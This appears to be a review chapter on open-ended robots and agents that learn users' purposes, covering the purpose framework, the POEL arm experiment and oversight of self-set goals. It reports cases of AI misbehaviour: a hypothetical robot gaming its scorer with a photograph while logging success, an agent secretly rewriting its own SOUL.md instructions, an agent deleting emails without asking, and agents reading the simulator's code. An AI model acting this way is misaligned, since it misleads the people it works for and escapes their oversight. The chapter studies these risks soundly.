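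*A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for robots that learn in homes, shops and other places their designers cannot foresee. Such a robot has limited time to explore. If it practises everything it finds interesting, it may learn a little about many things its owner will never ask for.

### Purposes, needs and missions

A purpose specifies what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever it works. One example is "sort fruits into different containers". In one kitchen this could mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The framework has three levels:

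- People have purposes, which apply anywhere, and goals, which are versions of those purposes for a particular place.
- The robot has its own purposes and goals. A purpose that designers build in is called a need, such as keeping the battery charged. A purpose that the robot learns is called a mission.
- The domain consists of the robot's surroundings and its body. Each goal corresponds to a set of states here.

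A utility function u assigns a value to each point e in an abstract space of descriptions. The purpose P contains every point with a value other than zero, and the goal G contains every observation o whose description falls within P:

$$P = \{e : u(e) \neq 0\}, \qquad G = \{o : \phi(o) \in P\}$$

Here φ turns an observation into a description. For example, it could turn a view of this kitchen into "each kind of fruit has its own container". Negative values mark outcomes to avoid. The robot is aligned with a person on a purpose if their goals refer to the same states of the world.

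The robot cannot look up a person's utility function, so the formal version includes a function that translates the robot's descriptions into the person's. The formal version defines a mission as whatever this function maps into the person's purpose, which makes missions correct by definition. The hard part is learning the translation, and the framework doesn't explain in detail how to do that.

Baldassarre and colleagues split the overall difficulty into four problems:

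- **Alignment:** the robot's purposes have to match people's. Designers can build purposes in, but may describe them wrongly. Users can state them in words, which are ambiguous, or let the robot infer them from examples, which takes up the users' time.
- **Arbitration:** the robot has to decide which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- **Grounding:** it has to turn a general purpose into specific goals for the place it is in.
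- **Competence:** it has to learn to achieve those goals.

The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different remedy. Suppose a shop robot whose purpose is to discard rotten fruit throws away ripe bananas. Its concept of "rotten" may be wrong, or it may be misreading brown spots under the shop's lights, and practising its throw would fix neither problem.

They also distinguish purposes that a single outcome can satisfy from purposes such as "learn to manipulate fruit", where the user will choose specific tasks later. In the second case, the robot should master as many relevant outcomes as possible, which gives it a reason to set its own goals.

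### A robot that visits too often

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary household robot. It has a need to recharge and a mission to be near a smiling person during the day. To compare options, it multiplies the utility of each purpose by a priority π and adds up the results:

$$U = \sum_i \pi_i u_i$$

The user first gives visiting a priority of 10, while charging has a built-in priority of 2. The robot spends its days visiting and risks running out of power. At night it gets nothing for visits and heads for the charger, but on one trip it passes the sleeping person and disturbs them. The user then lowers the priority of visiting to 5 and gives a negative utility to approaching people at night. The robot then visits by day, recharges when it needs to, and keeps away from people at night.

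The priorities alone do not explain why this works. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1, and charging has a utility of 4 when the battery is almost empty and 1 when it is almost full:

| Situation | Visiting | Charging | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First settings, day, battery almost empty | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Visits |
| New settings, day, battery almost empty | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Charges |
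| New settings, day, battery almost full | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Visits |
| New settings, night, battery almost full | 5 × (−1) = −5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Charges |

If charging never had a utility above 1, it would score at most 2, and the robot's battery would run out under both settings. So the user needs to know roughly the scale of a function the designers built in. The user also found both mistakes by watching the robot make them, which is acceptable when the result is a disturbed night but not when the purpose is something like "do not harm humans".

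For simplicity, the framework treats goals as end states, not ongoing processes. This restriction excludes goals such as hopping around a monument without touching the ground.

### Teaching an arm about blue objects

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, built a simulated robot arm that uses a purpose to guide its exploration. They started from LEXA, an existing agent with two policies. One explores situations where several models' predictions differ, and the other practises recreating images from the agent's memory.

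The new system, POEL, adds these steps:

1. A user says, for example, "Learn to manipulate blue objects", and software turns the speech into text.
2. An object detector lists what is on the table and where it is.
3. A language model picks the relevant objects from the list.
4. The arm starts near one of them, and the exploring policy earns a reward made of three equally weighted parts:

$$r = \text{novelty} + \text{near} + \text{lifted}$$

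"Near" is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and "lifted" is 1 when the object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. Each is otherwise 0.

The table held two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. The purpose concerned either the blue or the green cube. Cartoni and colleagues tested the arm on 24 goals, each given as an image: 6 arm postures, 2 reaching goals, 8 pushing goals and 8 that required putting a cube in a box. POEL did much better than LEXA on goals with the relevant cube. It also beat a reconstruction of ALAN, LEXA's successor, whose code was not available. POEL learned to put the relevant cube in a box, which the other two had not started to learn, but it lost some performance with the irrelevant cube.

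These results come from nine training runs for LEXA and only three for each of the other conditions. Cartoni and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work. The language model's task was also easy, since it only had to find the blue or green cube in a short list. A purpose such as "tasks with toys", which they mention but did not test, would require more understanding. The reward for lifting gives the agent strong guidance on how to put things in boxes, and they did not test how much each addition contributed.

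The purpose also changes only what the arm explores. Each goal is still an image from the arm's memory, so a user can read the general purpose but not the goal the arm is practising.

### Goals that people can read and reject

Several researchers have suggested that more meaningful goals would make agents easier to direct. Sigaud and colleagues think goals could connect what users expect with what an agent learns by itself. In their 2022 essay, Colas and colleagues point out that subgoals in language are easier for people to interpret. The full argument would go roughly like this:

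1. People can read a goal in words or code before the agent pursues it.
2. They can then discuss it, reword it or reject it.
3. The agent pursues the goals that remain.
4. Its behaviour therefore stays within what people have approved.

The first step is true of any single goal, but there may be too many goals for people to read them all. LMA3 collected about 9,000 descriptions in one small kitchen, and the goal space in the MAGELLAN experiments contained more than 19 million goals. Approving whole classes of goals, as the purpose framework allows, is more realistic than reading each one.

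Someone also has to read the instructions an agent writes for itself. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a reported case involving OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. An agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file meant to guide its behaviour. The instructions were in plain language, but nobody noticed for two weeks that the agent's behaviour had changed. The island agents also had a SOUL.md file, modelled on OpenClaw's, with an instruction not to modify it.

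Most of the earlier agents could not carry out the second step. In the checklist by Sigaud and colleagues, neither IMAGINE nor DECSTR can tell a tutor what it has understood or ask a question. An agent built on a modern language model can do both. A veto also has to cover hindsight relabelling as well as the choice of goals, because otherwise an agent can achieve a rejected goal by accident and learn from it as a success.

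The third step is the weakest, because the agent learns from its goal-achievement function and not from the sentence that people approved.

### The smiling photograph

Suppose the household robot describes its goal as "keep Anna company", and Anna approves. Its scorer checks whether the camera shows a smiling face nearby, so the robot could pass the check by standing in the hall next to a framed photograph of Anna smiling, even when she is elsewhere.

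In the first 100 attempts, the robot goes to Anna 50 times and to the photograph 50 times. Anna happens to be smiling on 30 of these visits, and the scorer accepts those. It accepts 45 of the 50 visits to the photograph. If the robot repeats each behaviour in proportion to its accepted attempts, the photograph's share of the next round is

$$\frac{45}{30 + 45} = 60\%$$

If the acceptance rates stay the same, the share rises to 69% in the next round and 77% in the round after. The robot still logs "kept Anna company" each time. In the purpose framework's terms, Anna's goal and the robot's goal no longer refer to the same states of the world, although they have the same name.

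So far the scorer has not changed. If the robot also retrains it on accepted attempts, 60% of its first new examples of company will show a photograph. The meaning of the phrase then begins to drift, and the robot cannot detect this from its own scores, which keep improving. Baldassarre and colleagues mention a similar risk, that an initially aligned system may drift from its intended objectives as it learns.

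Anna could stop this by saying that nobody came. The correction has to come from evidence the scorer did not produce. The island agent that withdrew its juggling record had such evidence, because it knew how long a throw takes. Reading the scorer's code would not be enough, because the reader would still have to find out what triggers `smiling_person_nearby`.

Readable goals therefore help people catch bad intentions and obvious misunderstandings, but they help much less with catching a bad scorer. Models that judge success have known errors, which suggests that bad scorers are common.

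### Why inventive agents are harder to predict

A more basic concern is that an agent that is better at inventing goals is harder to predict. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems "productively and predictably". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) strongly favours building such systems but treats solving their safety problems as a minimum requirement.

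Sheth and colleagues use a definition of open-endedness from the 2024 paper. It concerns an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Let L(t, s) be the observer's expected error about the output at time s, after watching until time t. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{novelty:}\quad \text{for all } t < t' \text{ there is a } t^* > t' \text{ with } L(t, t^*) > L(t, t')$$

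$$\text{learnability:}\quad L(t', t^*) < L(t, t^*) \ \text{ whenever } t < t' < t^*$$

The first condition means that if an observer stops watching, later outputs will always include some that are even harder to predict. The second means that an observer's predictions improve with more watching. The island agent that drew a new figure every session illustrates both. Someone who left after it drew the anchor would probably not predict the butterfly, but by watching more sessions they would learn that the agent avoids repeating figures.

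Sheth and colleagues take this to mean that a single safety test is not enough, because the agent may later behave quite differently. Guidance that worked earlier may also stop working as the agent and its environment change, and small early differences can make it hard to trace why something happened.

The argument is sound for systems that meet the definition, but it is persuasive partly because the definition requires an open-ended system to become unpredictable to a fixed observer. IMAGINE does not meet the definition, because its rule can produce only 136 new sentences. Unpredictable behaviour can also be harmless, as the drawings were, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment.

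Their examples vary in relevance. In one, an agent started deleting a user's emails after its software compressed its memory and lost the instruction to ask first. That is a serious failure, but the agent lost a rule during a task rather than inventing a goal. The example of the agent that rewrote its own instructions is closer to the concern.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their evidence is that OpenClaw's collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety work can fall behind, but it doesn't show that safety work must fall behind.

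Still, an agent with more meaningful goals can surprise people in more ways. A robot arm whose goals are positions for a box can surprise its owner only by where it tries to put the box. Expressing goals as sentences lets people read them, but it also lets the agent attempt anything it can describe and has the means to do.

### Safe playgrounds

*Is this machine playing?* accepts that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken oversight. It proposes that agents explore freely in playgrounds built for them and follow instructions strictly elsewhere, for example when driving a car or working in a factory. The researchers also want extra monitoring and containment during play. Their island recorded everything the agents did and kept them off the internet.

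Sheth and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including sandboxes and limits on actions with real consequences while oversight methods improve. They also suggest having simple monitors screen everything an agent produces and pass worrying cases to more capable ones, because people cannot check it all. Some of these monitors could read the agent's reasoning in plain language, so the proposals retain part of the readability argument.

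A playground clearly limits the harm an agent can do while it is learning. It is less clear that the agent will be safe afterwards, because it is meant to keep what it learns through play. The island agents learned a great deal by throwing a rock at things to see what would happen, but a household robot should not keep that habit. Its owner would need to check what it had learned before using it at home. Checking is easier if the agent keeps written notes, although the notes can be wrong. The playground also has to be secure. In the island's early runs it was not, because agents could read the simulator's code.

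### Biases that come with the language

Agents that get their goals from human language also inherit human biases. Colas and colleagues point out that this happens even in IMAGINE, whose invented goals reuse its partner's categories and focus on the same objects. Agents that draw on language models inherit much more, including false information and harmful stereotypes, which they could reinforce through their actions.

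A person who reviews an agent's goals one at a time may miss such a bias. If a household robot keeps choosing to help the women with the cooking and the men with repairs, each goal looks helpful, and the stereotype is visible only when the goals are viewed together. Vetoing goals also can't correct a bias that consists of never proposing certain ones.

Inherited ideas can narrow exploration for the same reason that they speed it up. Knowing that knives are usually in kitchens helps a robot find one, but a learner that relies too heavily on such knowledge may give up on promising alternatives. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) make the stronger claim that agents built on language models can combine familiar ideas and explore existing styles of thought, but cannot transform those styles, because every action they choose comes from a model of human language.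 On their view, even a tool that an agent writes for itself would only fill a gap in what people already think.

That conclusion seems too strong. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for fine-tuning that pushes a model away from what it learned from people, and reinforcement learning can reward results that no one has written about. They also say that testing for transformative creativity may be impossible, which makes their claim hard to check. More plausibly, these agents will tend to choose the kinds of goals people already write about unless something pushes them in another direction.

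Colas and colleagues propose that agents should treat what they inherit critically, as children learn to do. An agent with a body can test what it has been told, correct its model of human culture and discuss the corrections with others. This should work for factual beliefs, such as where the knives are in a kitchen, provided the agent tests them. The island agent that believed it could not climb never tested that belief. The approach works less well for values, because a robot can't find out by experiment who ought to be cooking.
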